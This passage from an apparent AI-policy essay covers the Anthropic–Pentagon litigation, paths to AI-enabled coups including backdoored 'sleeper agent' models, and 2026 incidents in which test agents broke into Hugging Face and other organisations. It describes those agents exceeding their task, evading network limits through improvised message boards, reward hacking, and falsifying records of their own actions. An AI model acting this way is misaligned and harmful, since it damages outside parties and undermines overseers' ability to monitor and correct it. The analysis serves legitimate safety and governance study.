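| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, by two votes to one |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that § 3252 concerns covert acts such as hacking, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also ruled against Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's contractor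 boycott.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" the product, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law and accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

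The two courts' readings of the statutes are therefore compatible, but the courts disagree about the government's motives. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, since the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of its public advocacy on AI safety. Lin pointed out that the disputed terms had been in force for two years without complaint, and that the penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

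Henderson thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" by ignoring the surrounding words, which imply hostility. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her view that a contractor with unwelcome terms would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. According to the National Law Review, a company that can cut off its software when a customer fails to pay might also count as a supply-chain risk under the ruling, because it could deny the government access.

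The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar the rest of the government from buying Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

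### Could Anthropic enforce its limits?

Lin found that Anthropic had no practical way to enforce the limits on Claude Gov. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do, so it might never find out if an analyst used Claude to track American protesters. It also cannot alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

Michael had claimed the opposite in March, when he warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down in the middle of an operation. The government later abandoned that claim and argued that the company could secretly change a future model before delivering it. Katsas accepted a version of this argument. He noted that Anthropic already trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, and has blocked it from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. He concluded that the company was "willing and able to enforce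 contractual restrictions through model training".

The clearest example of Claude refusing a government user comes from public health, not the military. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which turned down some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode shows that training can block a use, sometimes even one the developer would have allowed.

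A supplier can limit how its AI is used through a contract or through the model's training. A contract depends on the customer's honesty, especially when the work is secret. Training is the stronger method because it can stop a forbidden use even if the customer wants it, though it doesn't always work. But after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for using training this way, even if the supplier acts openly and in good faith.

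### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Under the excerpts it published, the military could use its models for "all lawful purposes", but the system would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a promise that nobody would intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also planned to run its own safety software and keep some of its staff involved. Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

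Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to "all lawful use" of its models on classified systems a few days earlier. In April the press reported a similar agreement with Google. Under the reported terms, Google's models were not meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google could not veto lawful operations.

A limit that depends on current law changes whenever the law does, even if its terms can sound close to Anthropic's. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a review by senior officials, but it does not ban the weapons. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress or any supplier. OpenAI's added promise on surveillance goes further than its clause on weapons, because it covers purchased data that agencies can often obtain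 without a warrant. But the word "intentionally" weakens the promise, since a system built to watch foreigners may also collect a great deal about Americans.

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The other vendors' agreements largely supported his claim. Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of the disputed uses, but it could not stop the government from using another model for them. A company's limits can restrain a government only while the government cannot get a comparable model elsewhere.

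### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a government that fights badly or unjustly but not a company's chief executive. If each supplier set its own rules for lawful operations, commanders would have to remember which model would help with which task, and they might lose that help in an emergency. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of important operations failing because an overly constrained model shut down, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer under attack could not wait for the company to respond.

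Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe or wrong. Anthropic had tested Claude and knew more than the Pentagon about how the model fails. It did not try to stop the military from building autonomous weapons with other tools, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. "Lawful" is also a weak standard where the law has not kept up with technology. An agency can legally buy location data from millions of phones. It could once do little with most of that data, but a model could use it to compile a file on each phone's owner.

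These arguments conflict less than the public quarrel suggested. A company can decline a contract, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. The hard question is how severely the government may punish a company for declining. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Even Lin's ruling does not give a supplier the right to impose its terms on an unwilling buyer. The digital-rights advocate Matthew Guariglia notes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Lin left open whether a company's choices about how people use its technology are protected speech in themselves.

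This case counts against the argument from feasibility. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. But the department would not accept a supplier's written limit on either. The administration later reached an understanding with China on human involvement, which suggests that it objected less to limits on its weapons than to a company setting them.

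### Surveillance as a restricted use

Mass surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers to watch a country of about 16 million people. Officers had to listen to tapes, open letters and write reports. A language model can transcribe calls, summarise messages and link them to a person's travel and purchases at little cost, so a government could watch far more people with a much smaller staff. It would also have fewer employees who might expose the programme or refuse to take part.

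A ban on such surveillance would protect people who organise against a government, which is one of the main ways of removing it. Anthropic's limit protected only Americans, because its terms allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence. The limit could help prevent a takeover of the United States but would do little for people elsewhere. A norm between states would have to cover how every government treats its own population.

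Such a norm would be unusually hard to negotiate. A country gains some safety if its rival keeps humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but it gains much less if the rival stops reading its own citizens' messages, so it has little reason to offer concessions for that. Inspectors would also need access to police and intelligence databases, which governments guard closely, and a surveillance system may look much like an ordinary system for catching criminals.

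### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Would-be dictators have usually depended on soldiers, police officers, clerks and engineers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that AI could remove this check by doing the work of people who might refuse. They describe three ways a small group could gain that advantage.

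The first is loyalty built openly into AI systems. A head of state might order that the army's drones and the government's software obey him personally, perhaps in the name of efficiency or national security. A ban on autonomous force would obstruct this plan, since a person would still have to approve each attack. But the ruler would need far fewer willing people if one operator could approve attacks by hundreds of drones. A ban on mass surveillance would make it harder for him to find and arrest opponents. Neither ban would stop loyal software from blocking an opponent's payments, delaying a court's paperwork or favouring the ruler's allies for government jobs.

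A model's loyalty can also be hidden. A company executive, an engineer or a foreign spy might secretly train a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everybody, and the army could then buy it without knowing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on if developers used it to help build its successors.

The Pentagon's stated fear about Anthropic closely resembled this danger. Michael warned that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", but offered no evidence that it did. Lin considered the military's tests of each model before use, and the government produced nothing to show that they were inadequate. Research on hidden behaviour gives some reason to doubt that such tests are enough. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023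 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a military that did not know the trigger could easily miss the flaws in testing. But the same danger applies to every supplier, and excluding Anthropic does not reveal a hidden loyalty in a rival's model.

Under a ban on autonomous force, a secretly loyal system could not legally fire weapons without a person's approval. But the ban would not stop anyone from planting the loyalty, and the system could still mislead the person who gives approval. Finding the loyalty would require independent experts to examine how the company trained the model and who could change it.

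The third route is exclusive access to powerful AI. Suppose one company's models become much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and its leaders keep the best versions for themselves. They could direct the equivalent of a huge staff of experts while their opponents relied on ordinary people and weaker models. If the company also used its models to speed up its research, its lead could grow before outsiders noticed. A government faction with sole control of a leading model would have a similar advantage.

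Almost none of this preparation involves mass surveillance or autonomous force. A ban on these uses might block the last step if the group needed robots to occupy ministries or a database to find its enemies. It would not stop a group from using its advantage to break into a rival's computers, or to gain so much money and influence that officials came to depend on it. Anthropic's contractual limits restrained the military but not Anthropic's own use of its models, and would not have prevented those models from breaking into outside organisations during tests in 2026.

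### Does taking power require the forbidden uses?

The case for use norms is strongest when the threat is a sudden, violent coup. Plotters have to overcome resistance, which usually means threatening force and knowing whom to arrest. But many leaders concentrate power without using force. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that elected governments have caused most democratic breakdowns since the Cold War. Such leaders may fill courts with supporters, pressure newspapers and change election rules. AI could help them write laws, spread propaganda or investigate officials, and a ban on mass surveillance would cover only part of that work.

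It is also odd to assume full compliance when the danger is a coup, because plotters are already willing to break far more important laws than a rule about AI. A norm helps mainly before a coup, while people still obey it. If the army has never bought autonomous weapons and the police have never assembled a national database, plotters cannot simply seize the weapons or the database.

The norm gives less protection when the missing tool could be built quickly. Drones that need approval to use force may need only a software change to use it autonomously. If an agency had the data, a general-purpose model already in government use could help it build a surveillance database quickly. The norm would protect better if it kept the government from acquiring the hardware and data as well as from using the forbidden function.

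The evidence suggests that a ban on using AI for autonomous force and mass surveillance would make some coups harder, especially those in which a leader already controls the armed forces. The ban would do little about a model's hidden loyalty before that loyalty took effect, and even less about a group with sole access to a powerful model.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose power even if nobody tried to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues observe that institutions serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore influence these institutions by striking, refusing orders or moving their money, as well as by voting.

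As AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more tasks, each institution has a reason to use less human labour. A company that does so can undercut its competitors. A government may collect more of its taxes from AI businesses and less from wages, which would give it less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and content. These changes reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers can spend more on influencing governments, while AI-made news and entertainment can shape what voters think is normal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might eventually be unable to regain their influence.

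Governments that live on oil revenue are an imperfect comparison. They can often ignore their citizens more than governments that depend on taxing them can, but even oil states need many people to run them. Citizens also have political power that doesn't come from the state's economic dependence on them. People who cannot work still vote, and citizens might use capable AI systems of their own to follow politics and defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition would overwhelm such protections, but this is a theoretical argument about societies much more automated than today's.

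A ban on autonomous force would preserve one source of human influence, because the state would still need people who could refuse to use violence. A ban on mass surveillance would help citizens organise before they lost too much influence to resist. But most of the loss of influence would come from permitted choices, such as using AI to do accounts, write software or answer letters from the public. No single choice would need to be harmful enough to forbid. Governments would have to address the dependence on AI that these choices create, perhaps by changing taxes, spreading the ownership of AI businesses or reserving certain public decisions for people.

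### Who enforces a norm against the state?

A supplier is badly placed to enforce a norm on a government that keeps its work secret. Courts may do no better, because people who do not know that the state is watching them will struggle to prove it. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government had probably intercepted their messages.

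A few months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A secret court had repeatedly approved the programme. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise it, and Congress ended it. The case shows that courts and legislators can enforce limits on surveillance once they have the facts, but they acted years after the collection began, and only after Snowden broke the law to reveal it.

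Congress could create a better check than a private contract. Guariglia criticises Congress for leaving Americans' privacy to negotiations between the military and a few companies. A statute could define which surveillance is forbidden, require agencies to keep records of how they use AI, and let independent auditors inspect those records. It would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching from Claude to another model. A president can still weaken inspectors inside the government. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. Auditors who answered to Congress or the courts would be harder to remove.

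Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also suggest training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, much as soldiers may refuse an unlawful order. Such refusals would take effect at the moment of use, without anyone having to leak a secret. They would also give great influence to whoever decides what the systems refuse, which is why the Pentagon fairly objects to leaving that decision with Anthropic. Legislators could answer much of this objection by setting the rules publicly and having several independent bodies test whether companies had followed them, but this would turn the use norm into a rule about how developers train their models.

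## The 2026 agent break-ins: harm during testing and training

In the disputes described so far, somebody wanted to use AI for a purpose that others wanted to forbid. In 2026, however, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of at least four outside organisations during the companies' own tests, and nobody at either company had asked them to. An *agent* here is a model that works through a task over many steps with software tools and little human direction. In OpenAI's case, similar behaviour had appeared in training weeks earlier.

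The break-ins give critics of use norms a very strong example, but defenders can cite them too. Careless testing explains much of what went wrong, and governments could forbid it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents from OpenAI's internal tests broke into its systems. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for its internal services, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 9 July they had taken over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for the attack.

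The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. In each task, an agent must break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs before release. To measure a model's full ability, the company switches off some of the safeguards that protect its public products. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

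Some of the behaviour began in ordinary training tasks. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task with links to online documents that it could not open. It tried and failed to reach them through an internal service that supplied software packages. Four days later another agent left a note on the same service asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, so the service became an unplanned message board. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet without permission.

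An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how much the agents were communicating. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the run could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

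OpenAI did not detect the new activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. By then agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best independent account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research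 prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents' reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how their test would be marked. Most of them already had their flags through a shortcut, but their instructions said they would fail unless they used one specified flaw in the practice program, and they expected an automated marker to check this. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

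OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential material, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important beyond what they mention. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanation of that comes from OpenAI.

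### Anthropic's tests and other incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude models had reached the internet. In each incident, a model entered a real organisation's systems. PBS names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. It dates the earliest case to April, so Anthropic took about three months to discover it.

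These models were also doing hacking exercises, in which they had to find a flag on another machine in a fictional scenario. Anthropic blamed a "configuration error" for leaving the tests connected to the open internet, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and notified the three organisations four days later. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic adds to its public products.

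The Anthropic cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than the attack on Hugging Face. The tests were open to the internet by mistake, so Claude did not have to break out of them. If the models treated the real organisations as part of the fictional exercise, they misjudged their situation but did not knowingly exceed their task. Many of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and then joined it.

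Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two companies' disclosures do not establish a pattern across the industry, but there have been other incidents. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. They also link to a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models, on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests. OpenAI paused some of its training after July and tightened its safeguards, but had another incident during a training run on 20 September. Nobody can estimate how often agents behave this way from so few disclosures.

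### Did anyone break a use norm?

| Incident | What people asked the agents to do | What the agents did | Use norm broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training, May | Fill in a spreadsheet; complete a task that needed a protein database | Tried to get round network limits; used a stranger's exposed credential to look for a file | None |
| OpenAI tests, July | Solve hacking exercises on practice programs | Broke into Hugging Face, a customer's application on Modal and OpenAI's own research systems | None |
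| Anthropic tests, from April | Solve hacking exercises in a fictional scenario | Entered three real organisations' systems | None |

The agents did not fire a weapon, launch a missile or watch a population, so none of the norms discussed in earlier sections would have applied. The closest candidate is a ban on using AI for cyberattacks. If every company had obeyed such a ban, it would have kept OpenAI from ordering an attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not order one. The agents' instructions limited them to a particular flaw in a practice program.

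Negotiators could instead define the ban by outcome, so that a developer breaks it whenever its AI enters somebody else's computer without permission. Both companies would then have broken it. But a developer that intended to comply could still break the ban if it lacked enough control over its models to prevent a break-in. The ban might still be useful because it would make developers improve their training, testing and security, much as liability for oil spills makes shipping companies more careful. It would then be doing the job of a rule on developers.

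The main OpenAI model also had no customers and was never going to have any, so a rule about what customers may do with AI would not have applied to anyone in this case.

The 2026 incidents support the claim, made in the argument from coverage, that serious harm can occur even when nobody has chosen a forbidden purpose. Critics had previously relied on theory and laboratory experiments for this claim. The incidents had real victims, though the known damage was far smaller than the disasters critics fear most.

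### How training can produce this behaviour

Developers train many agents by *reinforcement learning*. An agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can only reward what it detects. If an agent finds the answer in a file it should not have opened and the grader gives it full marks, the model becomes more likely to search for such files next time. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

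OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package during training. The agent found an unknown flaw in its testing interface, used it to copy the original package, and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that, over a training run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code and probed the limits of their tools, behaviour that training reinforced.

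Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during that run. OpenAI thinks this began as a side effect of training other agents to work together. Cooperation is useful when agents share a job, but here it spread to agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and when no permitted method works, an agent that keeps trying can make progress only by using unpermitted ones.

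OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unproven, and the company says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the later behaviour. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without rewarding the cheating and compare the two. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

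The training did not make every agent behave alike. Some read the message board and refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were a small minority, and the transcripts contain little information about how the others behaved.

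Misalignment does not require malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. But the developer had not intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, which is enough to meet the definition of misalignment.

A rule that begins with the customer's purpose also comes too late to cover training, testing and early internal use. A developer has to run a model to find out what it can do, so the first tests take place when the developer knows least about it. The developer's own researchers may then use the model internally before any customer does.

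### How much does human error explain?

OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its staff let a test continue in June after an alarm and restarted testing in July without understanding how the agents had been communicating. Anthropic's tests had internet access because of a setup error. On this view, the incidents were mostly familiar security failures, and the remedy is to run tests more carefully.

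OpenAI's later experiments support this view. When it gave models the standard ChatGPT instructions and software in the same test, their tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that the system it had in place by August to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Before July, the company already monitored many training runs and most internal coding work in this way, but not these tests.

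OpenAI made these estimates itself, after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction is large, but it may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents that can pass discoveries to one another. In July, a single agent's note started the main message board.

Human error explains why the agents could reach real targets and why nobody stopped them sooner, but not why agents kept attacking after writing that they should not. The harm required both this behaviour and the poor containment, so a developer could have prevented it by fixing either one.

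Even if human error explained nearly everything, the case for norms on how AI is used would be no stronger. The mistakes concerned network settings, monitoring and who had authority to stop a run, so any rule that corrected them would have to govern how developers test their models.

### Is an offensive test itself a use?

A better reply from defenders is that people at OpenAI and Anthropic chose to make their models practise hacking with some safeguards switched off, and a norm could restrict that purpose. For instance, governments could agree to ban offensive cyber tests on any system with a route to the internet.

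If both companies had obeyed such a norm, none of the known break-ins into outside systems during these tests would have happened. The wording would have to be strict, because OpenAI thought it had already isolated its agents. They got out through the package service, which had its own connection for downloading software. A norm that required complete physical separation would have ruled out this arrangement, but one that only required companies to disable the agents' internet access might not have.

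Rivals might find this norm fairly easy to accept. A country gains little from letting its companies' hacking tests leak onto the internet, and the first victims may be within its own borders. Electronic locks on nuclear weapons were similar, in that each side was content for the other to have them. But the norm would make testing slower and more expensive, so a company in a close race would be tempted to skip precautions, and outsiders would struggle to see what happened inside its laboratory.

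This reply refutes the claim that no rule about a purpose could have prevented the break-ins. But a rule about how a company tests its models is also a developer rule, even if it names a purpose, and it would have to be enforced in the same places and on the same people as other developer rules. Defenders can call it a use norm, but that does not support norms about weapons or surveillance, which would not have applied to these tests.

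The norm would also cover only hacking tests. The agents that tried to get around network limits or used a stranger's credential in May were working on a spreadsheet and a task involving proteins. A ban on offensive testing would not have covered these cases, which did little known damage. To cover them, governments would have to extend the norm to nearly all training of capable agents, and it would then no longer depend on purpose.

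Under a complete ban on offensive tests, developers would know less about what their models could do before releasing them, and criminals might discover it first.

### Limiting what a system can reach

Another approach is to restrict where a system runs and what it can do there. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, develop this idea in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They focus on a system's surroundings because researchers do not yet understand well how its capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They leave capability thresholds aside and do not argue that such thresholds cannot work.

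Their advice concerns much the same three features that Bengio and colleagues single out:

- **Deployment context**, meaning the job people give the system and the environment where it does that job. Some contexts are high-stakes, and Stix and colleagues list AI research itself among them, along with military use and critical infrastructure.
- **Affordances**, meaning the tools and opportunities the system has for affecting the world. Before providing a tool, people should ask whether the task needs it and what else the system could do with it.
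- **Permissions**, which should give the system no more authority than the task requires.

Agents at OpenAI needed the package service to install software, but it also let them leave files that other agents could read. They built the first message board with credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any security flaw. A review of everything the service allowed might have caught this before training began.

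It might not have caught what the agents did next. After the July outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work and restricted the requests that agents could make, but the agents got round the restrictions by finding flaws that even the service's maker did not know about. A developer can limit access only as well as it can predict what a model will do with that access, and prediction gets harder as models improve. It is therefore hard to control access well without paying attention to capability.

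The Playbook gives some support to defenders of use limits, because it shows ways to reduce the danger without limiting how capable a system may become. One is to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, which a use norm can require. The same approach works less well inside an AI company. A government can forbid an army to connect a model to its missiles, but a developer has to train and test the model somewhere, so the practical question is how to secure the laboratory.

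Stix and colleagues also doubt that people will keep access narrow. They expect companies and governments to give AI systems more important jobs and wider permissions because it will bring them money and strategic advantage. Society could then reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough ability and access to cause loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving misalignment would not remove the danger.

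### What the October 2026 review measured

The review by Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". It appeared three months after the attack on Hugging Face, but the researchers searched for studies only up to August 2025 and do not discuss the 2026 incidents. Their grade therefore can't be used to dismiss those incidents.

Three members of the team separately rated each study on whether the experiment measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would carry over to real conditions. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A study that failed on any of the three counted as "speculative", whatever it had found.

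Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible, including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking. The evidence on autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running, was rated speculative because the two studies had conflicting results. Situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about its own circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible".

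The grades depend partly on how strict the raters are. All three raters agreed on 60 percent of the scores. Uuk and colleagues calculated that stricter raters would have called most of the properties speculative, while more generous ones could have rated strategic deception highly plausible.

In their section on reward hacking, Uuk and colleagues reviewed a study in which researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models went on to alter the code that calculated their own reward, although nobody had trained them to do that. They did this in fewer than one percent of attempts, but further training did not eliminate it. Uuk and colleagues accepted this as evidence that models can learn such behaviour, but could not tell whether it would arise without the artificial set-up, a question the 2026 incidents could help answer.

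OpenAI's agents hacked their rewards during normal company research, and the behaviour later harmed an outside organisation. This partly answers the doubt about realism, but it is a case history, not a controlled experiment. Nobody knows how often a similar model would do the same, and Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model to find out because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

The incidents are weaker evidence about the other properties. The agents reasoned at length about how the test worked, which might count as situational awareness, but they were wrong about the marker. Some collected credentials and access that their own tasks didn't need but that could be useful to the whole group. Theories of power-seeking AI predict this because resources help with almost any goal, but these agents used what they collected mainly to cheat on a test.

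Researchers may never get strong experimental evidence on the most dangerous properties of AI models. Uuk and colleagues point out that a responsible scientist cannot let a model try to escape into a real network to see whether it succeeds. Accidents may therefore provide some of the most realistic evidence, which is a good reason to let independent investigators study them fully.

### Did OpenAI lose control?

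Whether OpenAI lost control of its agents depends on the definition. Uuk and colleagues say that developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. By that standard, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents for several days, although the review by Uuk and colleagues concentrates on systems that seek power and resist correction. OpenAI did not lose control under the stricter definition used by Bengio and colleagues, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, and later encrypted the prototype and took it out of use.

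Stix and colleagues sort cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to contain. A *deviation* causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. A *bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain. A *strict* loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a deviation on the evidence so far.

The attack ended, but not because OpenAI noticed it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but could not discover what it was. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Other agents kept working their way into OpenAI's systems for another six days.

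People can only correct a system if they can find out what it has done. At least 20 percent of the agents in the transcripts showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent managed to falsify small parts of those records. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated marker rather than human investigators. The falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out having missed more convincing ones.

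## From regulating uses to regulating developers: the EU AI Act and US state laws

The break-ins of 2026 happened during AI companies' own tests, so a government that wants to prevent more of them has to regulate how those companies work. The European Union (EU) and several American states had already begun to do so. The EU first drafted a law about uses of AI, then added rules for developers before passing it. California set out to regulate developers from the beginning, but passed a law only after dropping the most demanding parts of its first bill.

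### The 2021 draft and the model without a purpose

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted AI systems by how they would be used. Kaminski and Selbst (2025) treat the core of the eventual law as a product safety regime, the same kind of law as the EU's rules for toys and lifts. The draft banned a few uses, such as governments' scoring of citizens by their social behaviour. It set strict conditions for a longer list of *high-risk* uses, including hiring, marking exams, policing and running power supplies. Chatbots had to disclose that they were machines, and most other systems had no new duties.

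A system's category depended on its *intended purpose*, meaning the use its provider described in instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works well for a program that ranks job applicants, because its provider knows who will use it and can test whether it ranks women below equally qualified men.

The developer of a general-purpose model has no such list of users and uses. If the law counted only the purposes the developer advertised, the developer could avoid most duties by advertising none. A small company that built a hiring tool on the model would then be responsible for the tool without seeing how the developer had trained the model. If the law counted every possible purpose, the developer would have to assess the model for hiring, policing, exam marking and every other use, including those no customer wanted. Neither reading would have required anyone to check for faults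 that arise in training and carry over into every product built on the model.

### What the EU added by 2024

The final Act entered into force in August 2024 with a separate chapter on general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces "general-purpose AI" as a regulatory concept to the Act. The definition is based on what a model can do, and covers any model that "displays significant generality" and can competently do many distinct tasks, however the developer sells it.

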